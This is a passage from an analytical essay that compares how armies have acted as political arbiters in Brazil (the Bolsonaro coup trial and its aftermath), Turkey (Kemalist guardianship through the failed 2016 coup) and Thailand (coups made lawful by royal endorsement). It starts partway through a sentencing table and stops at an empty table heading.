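| Jair Bolsonaro | President; retired army captain | 27 years 3 months | Acquit |
| Walter Braga Netto | Former defence minister; general | 26 years | Convict on one count |
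| Almir Garnier | Navy commander; admiral | 24 years | Acquit |
| Anderson Torres | Justice minister | 24 years | Acquit |
| Augusto Heleno | Head of institutional security; general | 21 years | Acquit |
| Paulo Sérgio Nogueira | Defence minister; general | 19 years | Acquit |
| Alexandre Ramagem | Former intelligence chief | 16 years 1 month 15 days | Acquit |
| Mauro Cid | President's aide-de-camp; lieutenant colonel | 2 years, open regime | Convict on one count |

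Newsday's *Brazil's Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's 27-year sentence* (2026) lists Bolsonaro's five offences: attempting a coup, attempting the violent abolition of the democratic rule of law, taking part in an armed criminal organisation, aggravated damage, and damage to listed heritage. He is the first former Brazilian president convicted of attempting a coup. Garnier is the only service chief convicted in the case (Rojas, *Brazil Navy Ex-Chief Gets 24 Years for Coup Plot*, 2026). Fux convicted Braga Netto and Cid only of the attempted abolition of the rule of law. Cid received a light sentence because of his plea agreement.

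By the end of 2025 the panel had tried 31 people, many of them army officers, in four groups and convicted 29. Some had planned to kill Lula, his running mate and Moraes.

### Objections to the court

The defence said the case belonged in a lower court because Bolsonaro had left office, or else before the full Supreme Court. Fux agreed that the panel had no jurisdiction. In March 2025 the court had widened its rule so that it would keep cases about crimes committed in office even after the official left, and Fux objected to applying the new rule to earlier events. The majority replied that the court had been handling cases arising from the events of 8 January on this basis for two years.

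Lawyers also complained that they had too little time to examine about 77 terabytes of police files, and that Cid had repeatedly changed his story. His changes would be a serious problem if the verdict depended on him alone, but two commanders who had no plea agreement supported the main points of his account of the December meetings.

The objection to Moraes is harder to dismiss. The drafts had ordered his arrest and some of the plotters had planned to kill him, yet he directed the investigation, presided over the evidence and cast the first vote. The full court refused to remove him in March 2025, with one justice dissenting. Judges have good reason to resist such requests, since otherwise a defendant could remove a judge by threatening him. But the court could have given the case to a colleague who had not been a target of the plot. Keeping Moraes made the verdict easier to attack for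 both Bolsonaro's supporters and the United States government, which imposed sanctions on him.

### Appeals, a lighter sentence and a possible amnesty

The panel rejected the first appeals in November 2025. The defence wanted a further appeal, which Brazilian procedure allows after a divided verdict. In his vote that month, Moraes cited a 2018 precedent that allows this appeal only when at least two judges vote to acquit (Supreme Court, STF, 2025). Only one had voted to acquit Bolsonaro. The convictions became final and the sentences began, although Ramagem had already left for the United States.

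Bolsonaro's lawyers have since filed two requests for a criminal review, a procedure for reopening final convictions. The prosecutor-general opposed annulling the sentence, and as of mid-November 2026 Justice Kassio Nunes Marques had the matter and was due to bring it to the full court, according to VEJA's *Tudo o que se sabe sobre a revisão criminal de Jair Bolsonaro* (2026).

In December 2025 Congress passed the Dosimetry Law, which could shorten Bolsonaro's prison sentence by changing how judges calculate sentences for crimes against democracy. Lula vetoed it, Congress overrode him, and the Supreme Court suspended the law while it considered four challenges. Dominican Republic Post's *Brazil Supreme Court backs law that could slash Bolsonaro’s prison sentence* (2026) reports that judges could reduce the penalties for lesser crimes instead of adding all the sentences together in full.

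Bolsonaro's total includes eight years and two months for the attempted coup and six and a half years for the attempted abolition of the rule of law. If a judge counted only the heavier of these, the total would fall to 20 years and nine months, before any increase for the second offence. The actual reduction is unknown. The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026) reported that six of the ten justices, including Moraes, had voted to uphold the law by 6 December 2026. They could still change their votes until 15 December, and the suspension remained in force. Moraes has said he would recalculate sentences case by case. Prado's *STF começa hoje a julgar dosimetria e definir alcance da redução* (2026) reported that some justices wanted the plot's leaders to benefit less than those who had carried out orders.

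Bolsonaro, 71, was serving his sentence under house arrest because of poor health. His son Flávio had lost the October presidential election to Lula. Sóstenes Cavalcante, the leader of Bolsonaro's party in the Chamber of Deputies, said he was no longer interested in reduced sentences and wanted an amnesty for everyone convicted. Congress had not passed one.

### The officers' ranks

An officer with a final prison sentence of more than two years also faces a case in the Superior Military Court, which decides whether he is still worthy of his rank. Bolsonaro, Braga Netto, Garnier, Heleno and Nogueira face such cases. Cid's sentence is exactly two years, so the rule does not apply to him.

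Ten of the military court's fifteen judges are officers, including former colleagues and subordinates of the accused. The court has never before judged generals of the highest rank in this way, and one judge said that declaring Heleno unworthy would mean declaring the army itself unworthy. Bahia Notícias' *Ala de tribunal militar deve rever provas do STF para manter patente* reported in June 2026 that some judges planned to review the Supreme Court's evidence, which could help Heleno and Nogueira keep their ranks. The military court is not allowed to retry the criminal case, but it has no clear rules for deciding what makes an officer unworthy.

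That month the court unanimously refused Bolsonaro's request to remove the air force officer in charge of his case (Richter, 2026, *STM mantém ministro em julgamento de perda de patente de Bolsonaro*). The judges had expected to rule after the October election, but Imirante's *STM deve julgar perda de patente de Bolsonaro e generais em 2027* (2026) reported in November that the rulings would probably be delayed until 2027. According to Sputnik Brasil's *STM deve adiar para 2027 julgamento sobre patente de Bolsonaro* (2026), the court attributed the delay to unfinished inquiries, and the debate over an amnesty had also made it cautious. Until it rules, the convicted officers keep their ranks and military pay.

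## Turkey: an army that guarded a doctrine

Turkey's officers openly defended a doctrine, Kemalism, whereas Brazil's claimed to stand above the politicians whose quarrels they settled. Kemalism is named after Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the republic in 1923 and set out to make it Western, secular and Turkish. Officers judged elected governments by those aims, which gave them a clearer test than Brazil's officers had for when to step in. Defending the doctrine also made them a party to many disputes, since millions of Turks voted for religious or Kurdish parties that the officers regarded as threats.

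Atatürk gave the army conflicting instructions about politics. A 1923 law required officers to resign before they stood for parliament, but *The Turkish Military* (Sarigil, 2012) quotes a 1931 speech in which Atatürk called the army the guardian of the nation's ideals. For a generation the contradiction hardly mattered, because the generals agreed with the ruling party. When that party lost a free election in 1950, senior officers asked President İsmet İnönü, its leader and a former general, to annul the result, but he refused. Ten years later a group of younger officers seized power on their own.

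| Year | What officers did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Younger officers overthrew Prime Minister Adnan Menderes without the high command's consent | Nearly a year and a half of military rule; a new constitution |
| 1971 | Commanders threatened in a memorandum to take power | Prime Minister Süleyman Demirel resigned; technocrats governed for almost two years under military supervision |
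| 1980 | The high command seized power | Three years of military rule; another constitution |
| 1997 | Generals on the National Security Council demanded measures against Islamism | Prime Minister Necmettin Erbakan resigned in June |
| 2007 | The General Staff posted a warning about the presidential election on its website | The government won an early election, and its candidate became president |

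### The instruments

The legal basis was a sentence in the army's service code, first enacted as Article 34 of the Internal Service Law of 1935 and re-enacted as Article 35 by the officers who took power in 1960. *Motives for reforms on civil–military relations in Turkey* (Güler and Bölücek, 2016) translates it as requiring the armed forces to "protect and preserve the Turkish motherland and the Republic", whose characteristics, including secularism, the constitution defined. Brazil's Article 142 requires soldiers to guarantee institutions, which may disagree with one another, but the Turkish article required them to guarantee the character of the state, which a government could violate simply by passing laws.

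The military cited this provision as its legal basis in 1960 and 1980, according to *Democratic Control and Military Effectiveness of the Turkish Armed Forces* (Eldem, 2017). The commanders who signed the 1971 memorandum also invoked their legal duty to protect the Republic. Daily Sabah's *A scalpel to the military code’s coup article* (2012) reported that two retired generals were still relying on Article 35 in their defence. One was Kenan Evren, who led the 1980 coup, and the other stood accused over the events of 1997. Their reading had the same gap as the Brazilian one, because a duty to protect the Republic does not include the right to decide, against an elected parliament, when the Republic is in danger.

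Control of promotions mattered at least as much as the law. Menderes's government had interfered in promotions, which Eldem counts among the causes of the 1960 coup. The new rulers then retired more than 200 generals and thousands of other officers. A 1972 law gave control of promotions to a Supreme Military Council, on which the prime minister and defence minister sat with fifteen four-star generals and admirals. The prime minister chaired it, but the generals decided, so the high command chose years ahead which officers would hold senior posts in the next crisis. From 1982 nobody could appeal the council's decisions in court, and in the late 1990s the armed forces dismissed more than 700 officers for alleged Islamism.

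The 1961 constitution created the National Security Council, a body of generals and ministers, to supply the cabinet with information. After the 1971 memorandum, an amendment let the council make recommendations, and the 1982 constitution obliged the cabinet to give them priority. By then the council had five military members, four ministers and the president. A general ran its secretariat, which could demand information from any ministry and check whether the government had followed the council's recommendations.

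The generals used this machinery against Erbakan, whose Islamist Welfare Party had come first in the 1995 election with 21 per cent of the vote. At the council's meeting on 28 February 1997 they presented eighteen measures against religious influence in public life. They also campaigned against the government for months, with help from business associations, trade unions, most of the large media and senior judges. Erbakan resigned in June. The following year the Constitutional Court dissolved his party and banned him from politics for five years. Istanbul's mayor, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, went to prison for inciting religious hatred. Civilians helped the army as willingly as they had in Brazil, but in Turkey the army had written the programme they supported.

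Military courts let officers try civilians and shielded officers from civilian courts. After the 1971 memorandum, a martial-law court sentenced three left-wing student militants to death, and the state hanged them in 1972. Martial-law courts tried far more civilians after the 1980 coup. Military judges also sat beside civilian ones in the State Security Courts, which tried political offences. Officers answered mainly to military judges, and a provisional article of the 1982 constitution protected the leaders of the 1980 coup from prosecution. Menderes, whom the army overthrew in 1960, had no such protection, and the new rulers hanged him and two of his ministers after a special tribunal condemned him.

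The 1980 coup came closest to arbitration in the Brazilian sense. Militants of the left and right were killing about twenty people a day, and parliament had failed in more than a hundred ballots to elect a president. Many Turks welcomed the soldiers. But much of the country was already under martial law, so the generals shared responsibility for the disorder they said they were ending. Demirel, whom the army had now deposed twice, later asked why the killing it could not stop on 11 September had stopped by the 13th.

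A memorandum was the army's least demanding way to intervene. In March 1971 the commanders demanded a strong government that would carry out reforms in Atatürk's spirit, and said that they would otherwise take over. Demirel resigned within hours because he believed the threat. The memorandum was aimed partly at the commanders' own subordinates, because a group of left-wing officers had been preparing a coup for that week. By acting first, the commanders kept the army together, and they then forced the plotters out.

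### How the guardians lost their powers

In December 1999 the European Union accepted Turkey as a candidate for membership and asked it to bring the army under civilian control. Parliament amended the constitution in October 2001 to give civilians a majority on the National Security Council and to make its decisions advisory. A package of laws in August 2003 took away the executive powers of the council's secretariat, opened the secretariat's top post to civilians and had the council meet every two months instead of every month. In 2004 the army lost its seats on the bodies that supervised universities and broadcasting, and state auditors gained access to its spending.

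The generals could have resisted the reforms, and they distrusted the Justice and Development Party (AKP), which had governed since November 2002 and grew out of Erbakan's movement. But Eldem points out that most commanders saw EU membership as the completion of Atatürk's revolution and had repeatedly said so. Their own doctrine made the reforms hard to oppose. Güler and Bölücek read the parliamentary records and found that EU membership was the official motive for eight of the thirteen reforms they identified. They also found that lawmakers had deliberately left the army some authority over its internal affairs, including promotions, to protect it from misuse by politicians.

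With the council weakened, the generals went back to issuing memoranda. In April 2007 the AKP nominated its foreign minister, Abdullah Gül, for president. Gül had a background in political Islam, and his wife wore a headscarf. On the night of 27 April the General Staff declared on its website that the armed forces were "a party to those arguments, and an absolute defender of secularism", and would act openly when necessary. The Turkish military was openly taking a side, whereas Brazilian commanders who claimed a moderating power presented themselves as standing above the dispute.

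This time the government did not resign. It replied that the chief of the General Staff answered to the prime minister, then called an early election and campaigned as the victim of an unelected elite. The governing party's share of the vote rose from 34 per cent in 2002 to 47 per cent, and parliament elected Gül in August. A memorandum works only if its readers expect the army to enforce it, and the commanders, by doing nothing, had shown that it might not.

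The trials that began in 2008 did more damage. Prosecutors alleged that a secret network called Ergenekon, with members inside the army, was plotting to overthrow the government. In a second case, known as Sledgehammer, they accused officers of planning a coup in 2003. The AKP was then allied with the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States, and Eldem writes that Gülen's sympathisers in the police and the judiciary largely shaped both cases. Courts convicted 331 serving and retired soldiers in the Sledgehammer case in September 2012. In August 2013 they convicted 254 people in the Ergenekon case, including İlker Başbuğ, a former chief of the General Staff.

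Much of the evidence was forged. Some files supposedly written in 2003 contained traces of software that Microsoft released years later. The cases collapsed after Erdoğan, then prime minister, fell out with the Gülen movement at the end of 2013. The Constitutional Court found in 2014 that the Sledgehammer defendants had not had a fair trial, and a new trial acquitted them in March 2015. In April 2016 the Supreme Court of Appeals overturned the Ergenekon convictions because nobody had proved that the organisation existed.

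By then the trials had changed the officer corps. The armed forces lost 68 generals and admirals, about a fifth of the total, and other officers took their posts. In July 2011 the chief of the General Staff, Işık Koşaner, and the heads of the three services resigned together because the government would not promote officers who were in detention. Earlier commanders would have expected the government to give way. Erdoğan appointed their successors, and in that sense trials based on forged evidence gave him the control over promotions that the reforms had left with the generals.

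The law changed after the shift in power. On 12 September 2010, the thirtieth anniversary of the coup, 58 per cent of voters approved constitutional amendments that sent officers accused of crimes against the state to civilian courts. The amendments also let officers appeal against expulsion and removed the immunity of the coup's leaders. In July 2013, weeks after Egypt's army overthrew an elected Islamist president, parliament rewrote Article 35. The new text gave the army the duty to protect the homeland "against threats and dangers to come from abroad", to deter enemies and to serve overseas when parliament decided. It no longer mentioned the Republic and its characteristics, and a companion article barred soldiers from political activity.

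In a recording that leaked in 2011, and that he confirmed as genuine, Koşaner told colleagues that it did not matter whether civilians kept Article 35 or abolished it, because guarding the Republic was the army's "natural and historical duty".

### What officers said in 2015

Koşaner's successors may not have agreed with him. The best evidence on officers' own views comes from *Opening the Blackbox* (2016), a thesis by Metin Gürcan, a former officer. He surveyed 1,401 of roughly 40,000 officers between June and October 2015. Of these respondents, 93.4 per cent rejected the idea that the military should seize control and govern when necessary, and 77.9 per cent wanted civilians to have the final say in disputes over security and defence.

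Officers still believed in the doctrine. Some 83 per cent called Atatürk's thought the army's main intellectual inspiration, and about 40 per cent believed secularism was under threat, with far higher figures in the navy than in the army. Only 19 per cent trusted parliament. Yet they seem to have separated believing in Kemalism from having a right to impose it, a distinction Koşaner had refused to make.

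Gürcan explains that military custom required a soldier to carry out an order first and object later. Yet 90.9 per cent of those surveyed said they would not carry out an order they thought broke the law or the constitution. The figure was 95 per cent among lieutenants and captains and 77 per cent among colonels. Colonels were also the most likely to accept military rule. They made up a fifth of the sample but gave 48 of the 83 answers in favour.

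These numbers probably understate support for coups in the officer corps. The General Staff would not let a civilian firm run the survey, so thirty officers handed out the forms to people they knew, within quotas for rank and service. After two mass trials, few people would admit to an acquaintance that they favoured a coup. The sample also included only eight generals.

### The night of 15 July 2016

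Nine months after the survey ended, part of the army tried to seize power. The plotters had planned to move in the early hours of 16 July, but an officer tipped off the intelligence service the afternoon before, and they started that evening, while the streets were full. Soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul, and jets flew low over Ankara.

The plotters began by taking the military's top commanders hostage. They seized the chief of the General Staff, General Hulusi Akar, at his headquarters and, by his account, pressed him to sign their declaration and lead them. He refused, and they flew him to Akıncı air base outside the capital. They also captured the heads of the army, the air force and the gendarmerie, a militarised police force. Akar's signature would have let the plotters present the coup as an order from the top, as in 1980. They gained only his absence, which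 left other commanders unsure who was in charge.

Shortly after midnight, soldiers forced a presenter on state television to read a statement that announced martial law and a curfew and accused the government of undermining the secular order. The plotters called themselves the Peace at Home Council, after a saying of Atatürk's. They presented themselves as guardians, in language that had mobilized the whole army before, but the statement named no general, and no familiar commander appeared on screen to support it.

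The coup's opponents did appear in public. Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım had already called the operation an illegal act by part of the military. Erdoğan, president since 2014, was on holiday on the coast and spoke to a private channel, CNN Türk, by video call. The presenter held her phone up to the studio camera while he urged people to go out to the squares and airports. General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, said on television that the plotters were a small group acting outside the chain of command. Satana (2022), in *The New Civil-Military Relations in Turkey*, notes that senior Kemalist officers also opposed the coup publicly. Many had good reason to distrust the Gülenists, whom they already suspected of leading it.

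Mosques broadcast prayers and appeals from their loudspeakers through the night. Crowds surrounded tanks and blocked barracks gates with lorries, forcing soldiers to either stop or shoot civilians. Some conscripts, who said their officers had told them they were on an exercise, gave up, but others fired. Aircraft bombed parliament while deputies were inside. A brigadier general arrived at the special forces headquarters in Ankara to take command for the plotters. The unit's real commander telephoned a sergeant, Ömer Halisdemir, and ordered him to shoot the general. Halisdemir did so, and the general's men killed him.

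The soldiers on the Bosphorus bridge surrendered after dawn. Satana puts the number of civilian dead at over 200. The official toll of 251 also includes police officers and soldiers who resisted, but not the plotters. More than 2,000 people were injured. The General Staff counted 8,651 soldiers on the plotters' side, about 1.5 per cent of the armed forces.

Crowds made the coup harder to carry out, but they could not have beaten a united army. Within a few hours, enough commanders outside the conspiracy had declared against the plotters to keep the army from uniting behind them, and the rest learned from Erdoğan's call that the government had survived and was still giving orders. The result fits what officers had told Gürcan, although the conspiracy was much stronger among generals than his survey could have detected.

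Who led it remains partly in dispute. The government blamed Gülen, and most Turks agree. Akar testified that one of his captors offered to put him in touch with the preacher, but the officer denied this. Gülen, who died in 2024, also denied any part. Germany's foreign intelligence chief said in 2017 that Turkey had failed to convince him that Gülen was behind it. The involvement of Gülen's followers is well supported, but the evidence that he gave the order is weaker.

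### An army under the president

On 27 July 2016 the government dismissed 149 generals and admirals, roughly two-fifths of the total. Over the following years it removed tens of thousands of soldiers and civil servants under emergency powers, many of them with no proven connection to the coup. It closed the military academies and replaced them with a new university under the defence ministry. Ministers gained a majority on the council that decides promotions. A referendum in April 2017 abolished the military courts in peacetime and replaced parliamentary government with an executive presidency. In 2018 Erdoğan placed the General Staff under the defence ministry, a change the generals had resisted for decades.

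By 2024, little room remained in the army for the old doctrine. On 30 August, after the official graduation ceremony at the army's academy, a group of new lieutenants raised their swords, recited an officers' oath that the army had dropped, and chanted that they were Mustafa Kemal's soldiers. Erdoğan publicly asked whom they were drawing their swords against. In January 2025 a disciplinary board expelled five of the lieutenants and three of their superiors. The ministry said it was punishing a breach of discipline, not the content of the oath.

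That explanation is somewhat persuasive in a country where officers have overthrown governments in Atatürk's name. But the penalty was the heaviest available, and the courts have treated the two groups differently. Haberler's *Kılıçlı Yemin Nedeniyle TSK'dan İhraç Edilen Yarbay Türkoğlu Göreve İade Edildi* (2026) reported that in June 2026 an Ankara court annulled the expulsion of the battalion commander, Halit Türkoğlu. According to *'Kılıçlı yemin' davasında komutanlar için tarihi karar* (2026), on the Gülen-linked site Samanyolu Haber, the judges found that he had at most neglected to supervise his subordinates.

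Four of the lieutenants lost in the administrative courts. The fifth, Deniz Demirtaş, won and went back to work, but the ministry appealed, a higher court reversed the ruling, and the army expelled him again, as Samanyolu Haber's *Mahkemeden ‘kılıçlı yemin’ kararları* (2026) reported. In November 2026 the Constitutional Court declared the five lieutenants' joint application inadmissible, and that decision is final. According to Son Dakika's *Anayasa Mahkemesi'nden ihraç edilen 5 teğmenin başvurusuna ret* (2026), the judges ruled that the complaint, about the right to a fair trial, fell outside the rights that the court can protect in such applications.

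The five former lieutenants now also face one to four years in prison on a charge of making a false accusation. Their lawyers had alleged that the board first voted 7 to 2 against expulsion, then 5 to 4 in favour under pressure from the commander of the land forces. Prosecutors found no evidence of this. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish officers expelled after secularist oath face up to 4 years* (2026), published by an exile advocacy group, notes that the indictment came a day after two of the five had discussed their case on a journalist's programme.

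Those who welcome the end of guardianship can point out that no general has overruled Turkish voters since 2007. A religious politician can become president, and a prime minister no longer has to wonder what the National Security Council will demand of him. Sarigil was right on this point when he wrote in 2012 that Turkey seemed to be entering a "post-guardianship era".

Satana accepts that democracy requires civilian control but argues that Erdoğan has made the army his own. She writes that generals who had refused to send troops into Syria agreed to do so after 2016 in order to keep their posts. Little control passed to parliament or anyone else who could restrain the president. Eldem found that parliament's defence committee had a staff of four and that the defence ministry's budget request was two and a half pages long.

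It is less clear that the old army was a useful check on a leader of this kind. Its commanders had acted against Islamists, Kurds and the left, and when they governed, they wrote constitutions that protected themselves. The more valuable check came in July 2016, when officers who claimed no role as guardians refused an illegal command. An officer who owes his promotion to the president and has seen lieutenants lose their careers over a slogan has less reason to refuse an illegal command from him.

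Few of Erdoğan's opponents want the guardians back. When 104 retired admirals published a statement in 2021 criticising his plan for a new canal in Istanbul, Meral Akşener, who led one of the main opposition parties, called the statement "silliness" and told soldiers to stay out of politics. Her alliance instead promised to restore parliamentary government, and lost the presidential election of May 2023.

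## Thailand: an army that arbitrates in the king's name

Thailand's officers speak for a living king who can contradict them, whereas Turkey's spoke for a founder who had died in 1938. A general who has seized Bangkok therefore needs the king's signature. The king signs an order naming the general head of a ruling council, and later an interim constitution that pardons everyone who took part. Any commander who is still wavering learns from the order that his colleagues will treat the new rulers as lawful. The pardon removes the plotters' fear of a trial.

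In April 1981 a group of colonels known as the Young Turks took Bangkok with more troops than the government had there. The prime minister, General Prem Tinsulanonda, withdrew to a base in the north-east, and the royal family joined him, which showed officers everywhere that the palace supported him. The colonels gave up within three days after almost no fighting, much as Spain's plotters had done five weeks earlier.

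Supalak Ganjanakhundee, who studies the country's army, told a panel reported by Prachatai that coups in Thailand have never succeeded without the palace's consent. That consent can come afterwards, as in 1977, when officers removed a prime minister the palace favoured and the king accepted the coup. Chambers (2014), in *Obstacles to Civilian Control of the Security Sector in Thailand*, calls it the last coup against a royal favourite. The palace has endorsed every successful coup since 1947, but public evidence seldom shows what the king knew or wanted beforehand.

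### The alliance since 1947

Army officers and civil servants ended the absolute monarchy in 1932, and for the next fifteen years the army was more often the crown's rival than its guardian. The coup of November 1947 brought soldiers and royalists together. *The Making of Thailand's Praetorian State* (Pawakapan, 2022) traces many of the army's present privileges to the laws that followed. The coup's leaders abolished a constitution that had kept serving officials out of political office. A 1948 law limited the defence minister to policy and gave serving officials thirteen of fifteen seats on a new Defence Council. The 1949 constitution created an appointed senate as large as the elected house and named the king commander of all soldiers, although his orders still needed a minister's signature.

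The allies soon fell out, and in 1951 officers scrapped that constitution while the young King Bhumibol Adulyadej was on his way home from Europe. Field Marshal Sarit Thanarat repaired the partnership after he seized power in 1957. Kongkirati explains in *Thailand* that Sarit revived the monarchy to legitimize his rule and to unite the country against communism, with American support.

King Bhumibol was the army's junior partner until October 1973, when soldiers fired on a student-led uprising. One army faction withdrew its support from the military rulers, who went into exile, and Bhumibol emerged with more authority than any general. The 1974 constitution gave the armed forces five tasks: war, protecting the monarchy, suppressing rebellion and riots, state security and national development. Only the first mainly concerns foreign enemies. Pawakapan notes that later constitutions copied the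 list, which has given Thai officers more possible legal grounds for acting at home than Article 142 gives Brazilian officers.

Chambers, in *Thailand's Military*, counts fourteen coups. Other scholars count twelve or thirteen.

### May 1992: the king between the army and the crowd

General Suchinda Kraprayoon, one of the leaders of a 1991 coup, became prime minister in April 1992 without standing for election, although he had promised not to take the post. Chamlong Srimuang, a retired general and former governor of Bangkok, led huge protests against him. From 17 May soldiers fired on the crowds, killing 52 people by the official count.

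On the evening of 20 May the king summoned the prime minister and the protest leader. Television viewers saw them on the floor in front of him as he told them to stop their confrontation and settle the matter together, because neither could enjoy a victory if the country was ruined. The violence stopped. Suchinda resigned four days later, and parliament amended the constitution to require that the prime minister be an elected member.

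The army could not arbitrate this dispute because it was one of the parties, but Bhumibol could. His intervention came close to what Benjamin Constant had wanted from a neutral king. He did not take over the government or openly dismiss the prime minister. An amnesty decree covered both soldiers and protesters, so Suchinda could give up power without risking prison. It also left the victims' families without justice, because no court ever tried the officers who had ordered the shooting. The king stepped in only after three days of violence, and he addressed the two men as if they were equally responsible, although only one of them had troops.

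No clause of the constitution described what the king did. It worked because of his personal standing, which he could not simply pass on to an heir.

The army's reputation collapsed. *The Military and Democratic Backsliding in Thailand* (Panduprasert, 2019) describes how the shootings led to civilian reforms and the widely admired constitution of 1997. By the early 2000s, most observers assumed that the army had left politics for good.

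### September 2006

Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecommunications tycoon, won the 2001 and 2005 elections by landslides with the votes of the poorer north and north-east. He was impatient with checks on his power and did not owe his position to the palace. Royalist protesters in yellow shirts demanded his removal in 2006, and some asked King Bhumibol to appoint a prime minister himself. The king refused in April, calling this undemocratic, and told the country's judges to resolve the crisis. The Constitutional Court annulled that month's election, which the opposition had boycotted.

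In July Prem, by then president of the Privy Council, which advises the king, spoke to army cadets. Pawakapan quotes him comparing the government to a jockey, because it looks after the soldiers but does not own them. He said the soldiers belonged to the nation and the king.

Thaksin had put old classmates in charge of the divisions around Bangkok to deter a coup. The army chief, General Sonthi Boonyaratglin, bypassed them that July by replacing battalion commanders without consulting the divisions. On 19 September, while Thaksin was in New York, those battalions took the capital with yellow ribbons on their guns. Thaksin tried to dismiss Sonthi in a television broadcast, but the station cut him off. The king issued an order the next day appointing Sonthi head of the new council. Surayud Chulanont, a retired general and member of the Privy Council, became prime minister.

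Thaksin's allies won the next election anyway. In 2008 yellow-shirted protesters occupied the prime minister's offices and then Bangkok's airports, and according to Chambers the army refused to defend the government against them. After the Constitutional Court dissolved the ruling party that December, army leaders met politicians to form a coalition under the opposition Democrat Party. In 2010 soldiers used deadly force against Thaksin's red-shirted supporters, who wanted an election. Chambers fairly calls this a double standard. The generals decided who governed without staging a coup, by refusing to protect one government and using force to defend the next.

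### Three accounts of the tie to the crown

The political scientist Duncan McCargo introduced the idea of "network monarchy" in 2005. In his account, the king was the final arbiter in a crisis but mostly influenced politics through trusted people, above all Prem, who worked to place the right men in the right jobs. The army belonged to this network, along with privy councillors, judges, senior officials and some politicians. Pawakapan refines this account with the historian Asa Khampha's finding that members of the network had some independence and often competed with one another.

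Paul Chambers and Napisa Waitoolkiat describe a "monarchised military" that protects the crown and receives legitimacy in return. Officers learn through training, ceremony and official history that guarding the king comes before obeying a cabinet. Prem's remark about the jockey would therefore have sounded like common sense to cadets.

In *Thailand's Deep State, Royal Power and the Constitutional Court* (2016), Eugénie Mérieau focuses on permanent institutions rather than the king's friends. She uses "deep state", a term that first became common in Turkey, for the soldiers, judges and officials whom elected governments cannot control. She argues that this group built up the Constitutional Court as a kind of substitute king, able to settle crises after Bhumibol's death, because he was old and ill and no successor would have his prestige.

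The theories predict different outcomes when a king dies. A network that depends on one man's charisma should weaken, while an army with a strong royalist identity should align itself with his heir. If Mérieau is right, judges should arbitrate more.

Bhumibol died in October 2016, and a dispute over the new constitution soon followed. The junta's draft, which voters had approved in a referendum, referred deadlocks that the text did not cover to a panel of senior office-holders led by the president of the Constitutional Court. This would have written something very close to Mérieau's substitute king into the constitution. In January 2017 the palace asked for changes to the sections on royal powers. The junta agreed, and the final text replaced the panel with an older clause that refers such cases to constitutional custom. Royalists had cited a similar clause in 2006 when they asked the king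 to name a prime minister. The generals gave way to the new king, Maha Vajiralongkorn, as Chambers and Napisa would expect, while the courts kept removing politicians, which fits Mérieau's account.

Pawakapan objects to treating the army as a mere servant in any of these theories. The army has its own laws, budget and internal-security apparatus, and she argues that it needs them more when royal authority is weaker. Her argument fits the record since 1947 better than a theory in which generals only follow signals from the palace.

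None of these accounts can cover private conversations in much depth. Scholars can show whom the palace appointed and what it signed, but they usually have to infer the rest. Thai law punishes insults to the monarchy with three to fifteen years in prison for each offence. CIVICUS's *THAILAND* (2026) reports that an amnesty for two decades of political offences, in force since August 2026, excludes those cases. In November the police banned imports of an academic handbook on the country, citing national security, according to Khaosod English's *Thailand bans political handbook edited by exiled scholar* (2026).

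### Three days in May 2014

Thaksin's sister Yingluck Shinawatra won the election of 2011. From late 2013, protesters led by Suthep Thaugsuban, a former deputy prime minister, tried to force her out. The army chief, General Prayut Chan-o-cha, said his troops were neutral and would not guard her government. She called an election, which the protesters disrupted and the Constitutional Court annulled. The court removed her from office on 7 May 2014, leaving a caretaker cabinet and no elected house. Suthep wanted an appointed government to carry out reforms before anyone voted again, and the Red Shirts threatened to resist one.

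At three in the morning on Tuesday 20 May, Prayut declared martial law across the country. He did not consult the cabinet, relying on a 1914 act that lets a commander declare martial law without doing so. Soldiers moved into television stations. Prayut said this was not a coup and told the rival camps to talk.

On Wednesday 21 May 2014, the army chief, General Prayuth Chan-ocha, brought seven delegations to the Army Club in Bangkok: the cabinet, the senate, the election commission, the two main parties, Suthep Thaugsuban's movement and the Red Shirts. He chaired the meeting and asked them about an interim government, a referendum and whether reform should come before an election. They agreed on nothing, and he sent them home to consider the questions.

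They met again in the same building on the afternoon of Thursday 22 May. Prayut spoke privately with Suthep and the Red Shirt leader Jatuporn Prompan, then asked the justice minister, Chaikasem Nitisiri, whether the cabinet would resign. When Chaikasem said it would not, Prayut replied that he was taking power and walked out. His soldiers detained the people he had invited. Before evening he announced the coup on television with the other service chiefs beside him.

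Within days a royal order appointed him head of the junta, and he received it on 26 May in a ceremony before the king's portrait. In August an assembly picked by the junta made him prime minister, a post he held for nine years.

Prayut had behaved like a mediator for about two days, but his final demand, that the cabinet give up office, went to one side only. Suthep's side would have to end its street protests but would get much of what it wanted. Prayut did not need a bargain because his army, unlike Brazil's in 1961, held together. He may also never have been neutral. Suthep told supporters that June that he and Prayut had been discussing since 2010 how to end Thaksin's influence, which the army denied.

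In Nordlinger's terms, Prayut went from moderator to ruler in an afternoon. Pawakapan also classes Prayut's junta as a ruler, because it set out to remake the political system.

### Arbitration by senate and court

The 2017 constitution let the army influence who governed without staging a coup. For five years, 250 senators chosen by the junta voted alongside the 500 elected members of the lower house to choose the prime minister. Six of the senate seats belonged to the chiefs of the armed forces and the police and the top official of the defence ministry. A candidate needed 376 of the 750 votes. Without any senators, that meant winning over about three-quarters of the lower house, whereas a candidate backed by every senator needed only 126 elected members.

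Prayut won under this rule in 2019, and no senator voted against him. In May 2023 Move Forward, a party that promised to end conscription and soften the law on insulting the monarchy, came first with 151 seats. Its leader, Pita Limjaroenrat, built a coalition of eight parties with 312 seats, a majority of the elected house. On 13 July he received 324 of the 375 votes he needed. Only thirteen senators supported him, and most of the others abstained or stayed away. Pheu Thai, Thaksin's party, then left the coalition and formed a government with parties close to the army. *Thailand's Post-Authoritarian Praetorianism*, published by Fulcrum, describes this as a deal with the establishment, made largely so that Thaksin could return from exile.

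The senators did what an army does in a veto coup, but they did it legally, by abstaining on live television. Voters had approved the arrangement in the 2016 referendum, as the senators' defenders could point out, but the junta had banned campaigning against the draft constitution and arrested people who tried.

The senate's power to vote on prime ministers lapsed in 2024, but any constitutional amendment still needs the support of a third of the senators. The constitution also declares the junta's orders lawful.

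The Constitutional Court has meanwhile removed five prime ministers.

| Year | Prime minister | Reason the court gave |
|---|---|---|
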